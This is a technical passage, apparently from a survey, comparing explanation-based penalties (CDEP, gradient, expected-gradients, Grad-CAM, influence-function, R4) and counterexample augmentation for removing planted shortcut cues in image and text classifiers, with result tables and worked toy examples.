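Rieger and colleagues compared CDEP with penalties on input gradients and on expected gradients. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) introduced expected gradients, an attribution method that addresses a weakness of plain gradients called saturation. Suppose a network's output rises with a cue $c$ up to $c = 1$ and then stays flat. At $c = 2$, the gradient is zero, although removing the cue would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients would attribute the full 1 to the cue, because they multiply the average gradient on the path from 0 to 2, which is 0.5, by the distance of 2.

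However, integrated gradients needs a baseline, and usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations for each explanation. Expected gradients instead draws a reference image $x'$ at random from the data and a random point on the path from it to the actual image:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

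A single draw per image can be enough during training because the random errors average out over many steps. Erion and colleagues mainly used the attribution for purposes such as giving neighbouring pixels similar scores, and did not design it to suppress a planted cue.

### Corner squares and coloured digits

Rieger and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network thirty times with each method. Its average test accuracy, in per cent, was:

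| Dataset | No penalty | CDEP | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST, square in a random corner | 60.1 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| ColorMNIST, colours reversed at test time | 0.2 | 31.0 | 0.2 | 10.0 |

On Decoy MNIST, all three penalties worked about equally well. The original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues did slightly better than the other two, so there was no need for a more complicated attribution.

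On ColorMNIST, the unguided network followed the colours and was almost always wrong. The gradient penalty changed nothing. When the penalty was applied to expected gradients, the network reached 10 per cent accuracy only when the penalty was strong enough to make it give the same answer to every image, so it had not learned the shapes.

CDEP got the network to use shape, but only partly. If the network recognised shapes with 98 per cent accuracy whenever it ignored colour, a score of 31 per cent would mean it still followed colour on about 68 per cent of images. Or it may have followed colour less often and been bad at recognising shapes. A test on grey digits would help to separate these possibilities, but Rieger and colleagues report results only for reversed colours. Accuracy rose as they increased the penalty weight $\lambda$, which suggests the penalty was acting on the colour shortcut.

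The invented network above suggests one reason the removal was incomplete. If a network responded only when two pixels were both red, each pixel would score zero on its own, even though the network was using colour. Penalising single pixels removes the simplest way of using colour but leaves more complicated ways open.

Rieger and colleagues also say that CDEP needs much less computation than gradient-based penalties, but this depends on how much of the network someone trains. In their measurements on Decoy MNIST, one pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.8 with expected gradients, and CDEP used the most memory. CDEP has an advantage when the early layers are frozen, because the software can then skip much of the calculation. In a later version of their paper, Erion and colleagues report that expected gradients was faster than CDEP and needed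 less memory when they trained all layers of a large network. They accept that CDEP will probably be more efficient when someone trains only part of a suitable network and penalises only a few groups of features.

### Coarser maps, training influence and altered copies

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a method of the same name that uses the gradients reaching a network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse map of the important regions. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) moved the gradient penalty from the input pixels to this layer. This leaves less of the network to differentiate, but the mask must fit a coarser grid.

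Another penalty uses influence functions. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) explains that these are meant to identify the training examples responsible for a prediction, so that someone could correct it by removing or editing those examples and retraining. Friedrich and colleagues tested a version that estimates how strongly a change to each feature of a training example would change the network's parameters. It multiplies this estimate by the input gradient and penalises the product wherever the mask marks a feature as irrelevant. Computing the penalty requires second derivatives, and training must then differentiate it again. Schioppa and colleagues note that existing estimates poorly predict the effect of removing an example and retraining, and they show that an example's influence fades as training continues.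 The penalty uses a simplified estimate, so these findings may not apply to it exactly.

CAIPI, a method from *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018), penalises no attribution at all. It works as a conversation between a model and a user:

1. The software selects an example and shows the user the model's prediction with an explanation, usually from LIME.
2. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part.
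3. The software makes copies of the example in which the marked part is random, has another value or comes from a different example of the same class. The label stays the same.
4. It adds these copies, called counterexamples, to the training data and trains the model again.

The explanation only helps the user find the cue, and rationale-based augmentation then changes the model. The correction can therefore work even if the attribution describes the model poorly, provided that the user finds the cue. However, if a perfect cue always has the same position, replacing the marked part with the same part of another example from the same class puts the cue back.

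Schramowski and colleagues tested counterexamples on Fashion-MNIST pictures with planted cues, using a simulated user who marked every irrelevant part correctly. Test accuracy was 48 per cent without correction, 82 per cent with one randomised copy of each training image, and 85 per cent with three or five copies. The gradient penalty also reached 85 per cent, so altering the data worked as well as penalising the explanation when the marks were correct.

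### Six methods on the same planted squares

Friedrich and colleagues compared all of these methods, except expected gradients, on Decoy MNIST and its Fashion-MNIST version, both of which contain grey squares. They also included HINT, which rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map matches the object. They trained each network five times and chose $\lambda$ by test accuracy.

They also measured how much of the square each kind of explanation highlights. For this wrong-reason score, they keep the positive attributions, scale them to between 0 and 1, and count the share of the square's pixels above a threshold. The last three columns give the score on Decoy MNIST. All figures are in per cent:

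| Method | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, clothing | Square in gradient map | Square in Grad-CAM map | Square in LIME map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | 98.8 | 89.1 | – | – | – |
| No guidance | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Influence-function penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
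| CDEP | 97.1 | 76.7 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT (reward) | 96.6 | 58.2 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

Every method recovered most of the lost accuracy on digits. On clothing, the Grad-CAM penalty and CDEP recovered only about two thirds of the loss. With these two methods, accuracy on the training images also fell to about 90 per cent, from 99.5 without guidance, so they seem to have made the clothing itself harder to learn. For Grad-CAM, the cause may be its coarse map. If each pooling step halves the width of the image, one position in the last convolutional layer of this network depends on 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the picture. A penalty on the square in the corner then also affects any clothing in that quarter. This may matter less for digits, which leave more empty space around the edges.

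HINT did not improve accuracy on clothing. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that rewarding a model for using the object is not enough to overcome the cue. But they gave the reward a weight of 0.1 on clothing and 1,000 on digits, so it may have been too weak to have an effect. HINT also raised accuracy on clothing by 21 points when the masks were incomplete, which is hard to explain if rewards cannot work on this dataset.

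Attribution scores are lowest on the maps that the training acted on directly. The gradient penalty brought the score in the gradient map to zero, while LIME still highlighted about a third of the square. The Grad-CAM penalty had the same effect on the Grad-CAM map. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explanation method used in training. But the other maps also improved, and the accuracy on random shades shows that the networks' behaviour changed. With HINT, accuracy on digits rose by almost 18 points, although the Grad-CAM map highlighted more of the square than before. Ranking the methods by any one map would therefore misrepresent their effect on the network.

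Friedrich and colleagues then gave each method a deliberately useless mask, which marked a small rectangle that contained neither the square nor the digit. A method that works because of the mask should gain almost nothing from this. The changes in accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Correct mask | Half of the square | Useless mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
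| Grad-CAM penalty | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 |
| Influence-function penalty | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 |

CDEP gained almost as much from the useless mask as from the correct one. On clothing, it gained 12.2 points with the useless mask and 18.4 with the correct one. Much of its success on these datasets may therefore have come from a general effect of the penalty on the network rather than from information about where the square was. The weight $\lambda$ was a million, a hundred times the highest value Rieger and colleagues tried, so their Decoy MNIST result may not have the same problem, but they report no control with a useless mask. For ColorMNIST, a comparable control would penalise randomly chosen groups of pixels instead of single ones.

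The influence-function penalty was fragile in a different way, because its results varied widely between runs. Its loss of 22.1 points had a standard deviation of 39.6, which suggests that training collapsed in some runs. It was also the slowest method, taking 10 to 13 times as long as ordinary training. Counterexamples took only about twice as long, but they needed many more annotated images than the gradient penalty, for which a few dozen were enough. They also needed complete masks, because a copy in which half the square remains still contains the cue.

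Friedrich and colleagues also trained networks without guidance for 50 passes through the data before switching each method on. The gradient penalty, the Grad-CAM penalty, HINT and counterexamples could still correct the network, but CDEP and the influence-function penalty could not.

### Why a mask cannot isolate colour

A simplified pixel with only a red value $R$ and a green value $G$ shows the problem with colour. A red pixel is $(1,0)$, a green pixel is $(0,1)$ and the black background is $(0,0)$. To recognise a shape, a network needs to detect ink of either colour, which it can do with $R + G$. It can tell the colours apart with $R - G$. The gradients of these two quantities are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

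The gradient penalty is a sum of squares, so a mask that covers both channels gives a penalty of 2 for the shape signal and 2 for the colour signal. A mask that covers only red gives 1 for each. No mask of zeros and ones penalises colour more than shape, because the signals differ only in whether the two channels' gradients have the same sign. A penalty on the squared difference between the gradients would work, since it is 0 for shape and 4 for colour, but a mask cannot express it.

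On the advice of Erion and colleagues, Rieger and colleagues tried a similar idea with expected gradients, penalising differences between the attributions of the colour channels. Accuracy still never rose above chance. This may be because expected gradients multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and a reference. For a red pixel and a black reference, even the shape signal $R + G$ gets attributions of 1 for red and 0 for green, so it is penalised too.

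A Grad-CAM map gives one number per location, so it can highlight a digit without indicating whether the network used its colour or its shape. The influence-function penalty uses the same kind of mask as the gradient penalty. All of these penalties can target a cue that occupies its own part of the image, if the map is fine enough. Contextual decomposition can also distinguish single pixels from groups, which helps with colour. That distinction would not help in the same way with a cue that depends on several pixels, such as the category of a background photograph, although a mask could mark that background as a region.

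Counterexamples are less restricted, because they require only a way to change the cue while keeping the label. For ColorMNIST, a program could repaint copies of each digit in random colours and add them to the training data. It could use a mask of the digit to find the pixels to repaint, and no attribution would have to separate the colour from the shape.

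## Why a satisfied penalty can leave the shortcut in use

Suppose that a planted cue $s$ is always either 0 or 1 in the training data, and that a model's score depends on it as follows:

$$f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3, \qquad f'(s) = 6s(1-s)$$

The gradient $f'$ is zero at both cue values, so the gradient penalty is zero for any penalty weight $\lambda$. But flipping the cue still moves the score from 0 to 1. The function is steep only between the two values, with a slope of 1.5 at $s = 0.5$, and the training data contain no examples there. Penalising the gradient of a log-probability would not help, because by the chain rule that gradient is also zero wherever $f'$ is zero.

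### What weight decay adds

A network with two ReLU units can produce a similar step:

$$g(s) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-0.25) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-0.75)$$

The score is 0 until $s$ reaches 0.25, rises to 1 at 0.75 and then stays flat. Now add a shape feature $h$ that always equals the cue in training. Three models then fit the training data perfectly:

| Model | Gradient penalty at $s = 1$ | Sum of squared weights | Score when only the cue flips |
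|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(h)$ | 0 | 2 | Stays the same |
| $\text{ReLU}(s)$ | $\lambda$ | 2 | Changes |
| $g(s)$ | 0 | 10 | Changes |

The gradient penalty rules out $\text{ReLU}(s)$, but it does not distinguish between the shape and the step $g(s)$. Weight decay favors the shape because the step needs larger weights. This may explain why Ghitu and colleagues found weight decay so important to the gradient penalty.

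Weight decay helps here because the honest rule is as simple as the shortcut. If recognising the shape took weights with a sum of squares of 50, weight decay would favour the step. The spacing of the cue's values matters too. In Decoy MNIST, the grey square has ten shades that lie close together, so to use the shortcut and still satisfy the penalty, a network would need a flat stretch at each shade and a steep change between neighbouring ones. This may partly explain why the gradient penalty works so well on that dataset.

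### Zero gradients and smooth functions

Heo and colleagues make a more general argument about smoothness. They analyse a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, instead of a neural network. Their model predicts a number from two features, and the second feature is the cue. The correlation between its values at two inputs $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ is

$$k(x, \tilde{x}) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2} \frac{(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)^2}{\theta_i^2}\right).$$

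The length scale $\theta_i$ sets how far feature $i$ has to move before the function can change much, so a long length scale gives a smooth function. Heo and colleagues put a Gamma distribution on $1/\theta_i^2$, with mean $\alpha/\beta$, so a small $\alpha/\beta$ makes smooth functions more likely.

They then assume that the penalty has worked perfectly. The model fits the labels, and its derivative along the cue is exactly zero at every training point. Their Theorem 1 gives the following bound when the cue changes by $\delta$:

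$$f(x + [0, \delta]) - f(x) \;\geq\; \frac{2\delta\alpha}{\beta}\,\Theta\big(x_1^2x_2^6 + \delta x_1^2x_2^5\big)$$

The symbol $\Theta$ gives only the rate of growth. The important part is the factor $\alpha/\beta$, which remains even when the gradients at the training points are zero. The cue's effect therefore becomes small only if the function is very smooth. A user could in principle choose a long length scale for the cue alone, but a neural network has no separate setting like this for each feature. Weight decay smooths the whole function, including the parts that recognise the object.

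This result is safer to read as a statement about scale than as a guaranteed minimum. The proof replaces some terms with smaller ones and multiplies them by quantities that depend on the training labels. If one of those quantities is negative, the inequality reverses. The proof also covers only regression with two features and this kind of Gaussian process.

In an appendix, Heo and colleagues give a related result for a network with one layer of ReLU units. Even when the gradients at the training points are zero, changing the cue can move the output by at most an amount that grows with the sum of the squared weights. This upper limit shows that small weights would restrict the shortcut, but not that large weights must produce one.

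In the small two-feature example from the paper's introduction, the boundary between the classes bent when the model was trained with the gradient penalty but without weight decay. Adding strong weight decay straightened it.

### Training on altered cues

The alternative that Heo and colleagues propose does not penalise an explanation. It alters the masked features, keeps the label and trains the model to give the same answer. It is a form of rationale-based augmentation in which the altered copies are meant to be as difficult as possible:

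$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + a \max_{|\epsilon_i| \leq \kappa} \ell\big(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $a$ is the weight of the second term and $\kappa$ is the largest change allowed to any feature. The mask $m$ is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the rest, so multiplying by it leaves the object unchanged. Finding the exact maximum is usually too hard for a neural network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations:

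- Random noise: the software adds Gaussian noise to the masked features of several copies and averages their losses.
- Worst-case search: the software changes the masked features in small steps that raise the loss, and keeps every change within $\kappa$. Heo and colleagues used seven steps and saw little benefit from more.
- Interval bounds: the software replaces each masked feature with the whole range from $\kappa$ below its value to $\kappa$ above it. It then calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each class's score. Training uses the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others.

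Interval bounds always account for the most harmful alteration, which a search can miss, but they can greatly overestimate its effect. For the step $g(s)$, let the cue be anywhere from 0 to 1. The first term of $g$ then lies between 0 and 1.5, and the second between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic ignores how the two terms are related and gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5, although the score always stays between 0 and 1. Such errors build up over the layers, so Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers.

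The size of $\kappa$ also matters. Take the score $f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$ and a training example with $s = 1$ and label 1. If training lowers the cue by 0.2, the score is still 0.90 and the loss is small. If it lowers the cue by 1, the score is 0 and the model has to change. Heo and colleagues saw a similar pattern on their half-image version of Decoy MNIST. With worst-case search, accuracy was 19.1 per cent when $\kappa$ was 0.1, 62.5 per cent when it was 1 and 74.6 per cent when it was 2, but fell to 57.0 per cent when $\kappa$ was 5.

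Their Theorem 2 bounds the effect of the cue after this kind of training, again for a Gaussian process with two features:

$$|f(x + [0,\delta]) - f(x)| \;\leq\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max} f_{\max}$$

In this bound, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest change in the cue and $f_{\max}$ is the largest value of the function. The coverage $C$ is the largest distance, along the cue, from any possible input to the nearest input on which the trained model has a small loss. Suppose the cue ranges from 0 to 1. If the loss is small only at the two ends, $C$ is 0.5. If it is small from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.7 to 1, $C$ is 0.2. If it is small everywhere, $C$ and the bound are both zero, however rough the function is.

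The theorem describes what training would achieve if it succeeded, but does not show that it will. $C$ depends on the finished model, and nothing in the theorem makes it small. Smoothness still helps, because $\alpha/\beta$ also appears in this bound.

### Cues with many copies

Altering the cue works less well when many features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues show this for random noise in a linear regression. Each of $D$ irrelevant features equals the label exactly. One relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Training adds independent noise of variance 1 to every irrelevant feature, and the best weights are then

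$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K+D}, \qquad w_{\text{irrelevant}} = \frac{1}{K+D} \text{ for each copy.}$$

Let $K$ be 10. With 10 irrelevant copies, the relevant feature gets a weight of 0.5. With 90 copies, it gets only 0.1, and the copies together get 0.9. Independent noise averages out, so the mean of the 90 noisy copies has a variance of 1/90 and predicts the label better than the relevant feature, whose variance is 1/10.

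The result depends on the noise averaging out across the copies. If training added the same random number to every copy, the noise would not average out, and the relevant feature would have a weight of 10/11, or about 0.91, however many copies there were. Sharing the noise in this way resembles replacing a whole cue with another one instead of adding noise to separate pixels. An exact worst-case search would also avoid the averaging, because in a linear model the most harmful alteration moves every copy in the same direction. Its effect is $\kappa$ times the total weight on the copies, whether there are 10 or 90.

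The result therefore applies directly only to random noise. Heo and colleagues extend the concern to the other two methods because neither finds the exact maximum in a neural network. This argument about imperfect approximations is plausible, but the formula does not prove it.

### Results when the cue fills half the image

The half-image version of Decoy MNIST is a demanding test of this problem. With three colour channels, the cue covers 1,176 numbers, and according to Heo and colleagues every pixel in that half reveals the label. The table gives their results in per cent, on test images with a misleading cue:

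| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| CDEP | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 26.7 | 17.6 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Worst-case search and CDEP | 84.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |
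| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 |

Random noise did much worse than worst-case search and interval bounds, the other two ways of altering the cue, as the linear example would suggest. The gradient penalty did about as well as those two, and all three left at least a quarter of the images misclassified. Combining the penalty with either worst-case search or interval bounds cut the error to about 3 per cent.

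Both parts of the combination were necessary. With worst-case search, a $\kappa$ of 3 and a penalty weight of 1, accuracy was 96.9 per cent. It fell to 75.5 per cent when Heo and colleagues reduced the penalty weight almost to zero, and to 59.5 per cent when they reduced $\kappa$ almost to zero instead. Smaller reductions had less effect, with accuracy at 96.8 per cent for a penalty weight of 0.1 and 95.1 per cent for a $\kappa$ of 1.

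The gradients may explain why the two methods complement each other. With the gradient penalty alone, the median size of the gradient on the cue was 0.0023. With interval bounds alone it was 6.7, almost 3,000 times as large, although accuracy was only four points lower. But as a share of the gradient on the digit, the gradient on the cue was larger with the penalty (0.26) than with interval bounds (0.05). The penalty had made both gradients small, while interval bounds had made the network respond much more to the digit than to the cue. A researcher who judged the two networks by the size of the penalised gradient would have expected their behaviour to differ far more than it did.

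The penalised network could have scored 72.5 per cent whether or not it still used the cue. Under the simple model of reliance used earlier, a network would get this score if it followed the misleading cue on a quarter of images and read the others almost perfectly, but it would also get this score if it ignored the cue and misread more than a quarter of the digits. Heo and colleagues suspect that the penalty smoothed the network too much, which would fit the second explanation. A test on digits without a cue would distinguish the two explanations, but they do not report one.

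A penalty on integrated gradients would detect the step between the two flat points of $f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$, because with a baseline of 0 this attribution gives the cue a score of 1 when $s = 1$. Yet the network trained with this penalty scored only 26.7 per cent, far less than with the penalty on plain gradients. An attribution that avoids one weakness of the gradient is therefore not necessarily a better training signal. Unequal tuning may also have contributed, since Heo and colleagues describe tuning weight decay for the gradient penalty but not for the other explanation penalties.

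In a small vision transformer, a network that compares parts of an image through attention, a penalty on the attention map raised accuracy from 10.0 to 19.0 per cent. Worst-case search alone raised it to 64.6 per cent. Combining the two gave 63.1 per cent, so adding an explanation penalty does not always help.

### CDEP on small and large cues

CDEP, the penalty on contextual decomposition scores, did no better than training without guidance on the half-image dataset. It had reached about 97 per cent with grey squares in the corners, in experiments by Rieger and colleagues and by Friedrich and colleagues. Heo and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the cue, which takes up much more of the image in their version, making it harder to stop a network from depending on it.

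This explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the cue also changes sides, and the networks and penalty weights differ. Heo and colleagues tried weights up to 1,000 for CDEP, while Friedrich and colleagues used a million. Their test with a useless mask also suggested that CDEP's success on corner squares may have had little to do with locating the cue, which would make its failure on a harder cue less surprising.

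The CDEP penalty could not correct the network alone on this dataset, but adding it to worst-case search raised accuracy from 67.6 to 84.8 per cent.

### Penalising gradients around each example

The stricter gradient penalty that Ghitu and colleagues tried on Decoy MNIST covers a region around each training example. They call the method "robustly right for the right reasons", or R4, and its loss is

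$$L = \ell\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert < \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert.$$

For $f(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$ and an example at $s = 0$, the ordinary penalty measures a gradient of 0. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, R4 measures a gradient of about 0.54, although the score changes by only 0.028. A steep step can therefore show up in the gradient before it has much effect on the output. But the step $g(s)$ is flat up to 0.25, so R4 would also measure a gradient of 0 there unless $\epsilon$ were larger than 0.25.

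If the masked gradient is never larger than $\delta^*$ in the region, moving the cue a distance $d$ within it can change the output by at most $\delta^* d$. This follows from the definition of a slope. Ghitu and colleagues derive a looser limit with an extra term for curvature. They assume that a small gradient implies a small second derivative, which is not true of a function with fine ripples. Their limit still holds because it is higher than the first one, but their derivation does not support the claim that curvature gives R4 an advantage over combining interval bounds with the ordinary penalty.

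The largest gradient in a region is again too hard to compute exactly, so R4 has three versions. The first takes the largest value among random samples, and the second searches for the maximum step by step. Both can underestimate it. The third applies interval arithmetic to the network's output calculation and then to its gradient calculation, which gives an upper limit on the maximum.

In describing these versions, Ghitu and colleagues measure how much the gradient changes within the region. That alone would not be enough, because a model whose output depends linearly on the cue has the same gradient everywhere. Training must also keep the gradient small at the original example, as the loss above requires.

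Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 on three datasets with planted cues. One is Decoy MNIST with a square in a random corner. Another has skin images with a coloured patch in the corner. The third has film reviews in which every positive training review starts with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while each test review contains one of the two words at random. The table gives average accuracy, then accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

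| Method | Digits | Skin images | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 63.9 / 22.4 | 50.3 / 48.4 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 92.2 / 85.4 | 68.4 / 68.3 | 71.4 / 64.7 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 93.1 / 88.1 | 70.2 / 70.1 | – |
| R4 with random samples | 93.3 / 88.9 | 71.1 / 69.5 | 78.2 / 74.0 |
| R4 with search | 93.5 / 89.5 | 72.3 / 70.5 | 86.8 / 83.0 |
| R4 with interval bounds | 97.0 / 94.7 | 78.2 / 78.1 | – |

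On the two image datasets, only the version with interval bounds clearly improved on earlier methods. On film reviews, R4 with search scored 15 points higher than the ordinary penalty, although its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points between runs.

The 97.0 per cent on digits is not comparable with the 96.9 per cent that Heo and colleagues report, because their cue fills half the image. It also does not show that corner squares require R4. Friedrich and colleagues reached 98.8 per cent on corner squares with the ordinary gradient penalty, but they used a convolutional network, whereas Ghitu and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer. Ghitu and colleagues give no accuracy on the skin images for a network trained without patches, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the cue.

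There is better evidence that R4 with interval bounds depends on the mask. Ghitu and colleagues trained it on digits without weight decay. Changing the weight decay or removing some of the masks made little difference, but worst-group accuracy collapsed when they removed all of them. The ordinary penalty, by contrast, had depended mainly on weight decay.

Another measure is the range over which the gradient could vary when the features under it changed. On digits, the ordinary penalty reduced this range from 497 to 4.4 for the cue, but also from 332 to 7.7 for the rest of the image. R4 with interval bounds reduced it to 0.9 for the cue and left it at 39.4 for the rest. This fits the idea that the ordinary method smooths the digit along with the cue. However, the measure is biased towards R4 because it uses the same interval arithmetic that R4 acts on in training, so the accuracy figures are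 stronger evidence.

R4 can also meet its objective at the expense of accuracy on the task. When Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers, the interval version's worst-group accuracy fell quickly, while the range of its gradients on the cue stayed close to zero. The other two versions lost less accuracy and, at some network sizes, were up to 40 points more accurate than earlier methods. Keeping the gradient very small throughout the region may therefore rule out the shortcut without ensuring that the network learns the digits.

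### When regularisation weakens the real evidence

Weight decay has no mask, so it acts on useful features as well as on the cue. A linear model shows that it can even increase reliance on a shortcut. Let a useful feature $u$ equal the label, and let a shortcut feature $s$ have a correlation of 0.9 with it. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Ordinary regression finds the correct weights, 1 for $u$ and 0 for $s$. Adding a penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights gives

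$$w_u = 0.725, \qquad w_s = 0.225.$$

The penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large weight, so it moves some of the reliance to the shortcut. A gradient penalty with a mask on $s$ would add only $\lambda w_s^2$, and the correct weights would remain the best solution.

*Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies this problem with penalties on a model's weights instead of its explanations. The model combines three groups of features: known causes of the label, unknown causes, and shortcuts. Because the last two groups are mixed together, most of the methods tested there have to penalise both the same way.

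In Hong and colleagues' synthetic data, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes. The model could get the same information from those causes, and two of the four penalties did not penalize their weights. When the shortcut was correlated with the unidentified causes, three of the four penalties made the model depend on it more. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights moved all the weight to the shortcut, because one shortcut feature could replace two real causes. A penalty on squared weights divided the weight between the shortcut and those causes. Hong and colleagues also present a proof that a squared penalty cannot increase the weight on a shortcut, which conflicts with their own experiment and with the calculation above.

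Only causal-effect regularisation removed the shortcut in this setting. It penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label. Hong and colleagues set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for the other features, so the method penalised the shortcut 1,000 times as strongly. It succeeded because the experimenters had specified which feature to penalise most, much as they would with a mask.

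The strength of regularisation was also hard to set. In a text task where negation words gave away the label, Hong and colleagues found that penalty weights above 0.01 reduced reliance on the shortcut but made the predictions worse. On digits with a planted colour, raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the area under the ROC curve by nearly 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. These experiments show a risk of relying on weight decay to remove any shortcut use that remains after a gradient penalty, although they did not test explanation penalties themselves.

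*Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) changes the penalty to protect useful features. It works on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by links, and divides the gradients on irrelevant nodes by the total gradient on all nodes. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor therefore leaves the ratio unchanged. But a model can also lower the ratio by becoming more sensitive to relevant nodes while still using the irrelevant ones just as much. And if the cue $s$ takes only the values 0 and 1 and enters the model through $3s^2 - 2s^3$, whose slope is zero at both values, the ratio is zero at every training example as long as the model has some gradient on a relevant feature, even though flipping the cue still changes the score.

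## Planted words in text and training on human rationales

An explanation penalty has to work differently on text because a word can't change slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. A network represents each word by an embedding, a list of numbers, and the input gradient describes a small change to that list, which usually leads to a point that matches no word. The step $3s^2 - 2s^3$ from the previous section, which is flat at both values of the cue and steep between them, is a realistic problem in text because training sentences may contain one planted word or the other, but never anything in between.

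The network also learns the embeddings, so training can change both the numbers that represent a planted word and how later layers use them, whereas the value of a grey square in a picture is fixed.

A further difficulty arises in transformers, which use attention to move information between words. Take an invented review in which "video" is the planted cue for a negative label:

> A clumsy video film.

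Suppose that the position of "clumsy" takes in information from "video" in the first layer, and that the position the classifier reads attends only to "clumsy" in the last layer. A map of last-layer attention then gives "clumsy" 100 per cent and "video" nothing. A penalty on the map's weight for "video" would already be zero, although the answer may still depend on "video".

### Three kinds of planted word

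The CDEP penalty follows a word's contribution through every layer, so it is less exposed to this problem. Rieger and colleagues tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained an LSTM on three altered versions:

| Word in positive / negative sentences | Sentences with the cue | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with CDEP |
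|---|---|---|---|
| "text" / "video", inserted at random places | 100% | 56.6% | 75.4% |
| "a" / "the", replacing the original article | 27% | 57.8% | 68.2% |
| "she" / "he", replacing the original pronoun | about 2% | 64.2% | 78.0% |

CDEP improved accuracy in all three cases, but the results do not show that it removed the shortcuts. Rieger and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the same LSTM trained on unaltered sentences, either in the paper or in its supplement. If that figure were 80 per cent, CDEP would have recovered about 80 per cent of the lost accuracy in the first version, compared with about 66 per cent if it were 85 per cent.

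The tests also differ in what they measure. Rieger and colleagues describe inserting "text" and "video" only into the training set, and chose words that did not otherwise occur in the data, so the test sentences seem to contain neither word. If so, an accuracy of 75.4 per cent shows that the network learned something about sentiment, but the network could still rely on "video" whenever the word appeared. The other two tests are more direct, because articles and pronouns occur naturally in test sentences of both classes.

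The unpenalised network's score of 57.8 per cent for articles is puzzling, however. If it guessed on the 27 per cent of sentences with an article and was right on 80 per cent of the others, it would score about 72 per cent overall. Either the figure covers only sentences with an article, a restriction Rieger and colleagues state only for pronouns, or the planted rule also harmed learning on the other sentences.

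The pronoun sample is small. The standard SST test set has 1,821 sentences, and 2 per cent of that is about 36, so the gain of 13.8 points would amount to about five sentences. There is also no control with a useless mask, although such a control on Decoy MNIST gave CDEP almost its full gain.

### Forbidden words and right evidence

CDEP's target for the planted words was zero, which tells the network what to ignore, whereas a human rationale usually marks the right evidence. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, tried both kinds of guidance with the same loss:

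$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} (a_i - t)^2$$

Here $I$ is the set of listed words in a comment, $a_i$ is the integrated-gradients attribution of word $i$, and $t$ is the target. Their classifier was a convolutional network that labeled Wikipedia comments as toxic or non-toxic. They listed identity terms such as "gay" with $t = 0$ to discourage the network from using them as evidence, and toxic words with $t = 1$ to mark them as the right evidence.

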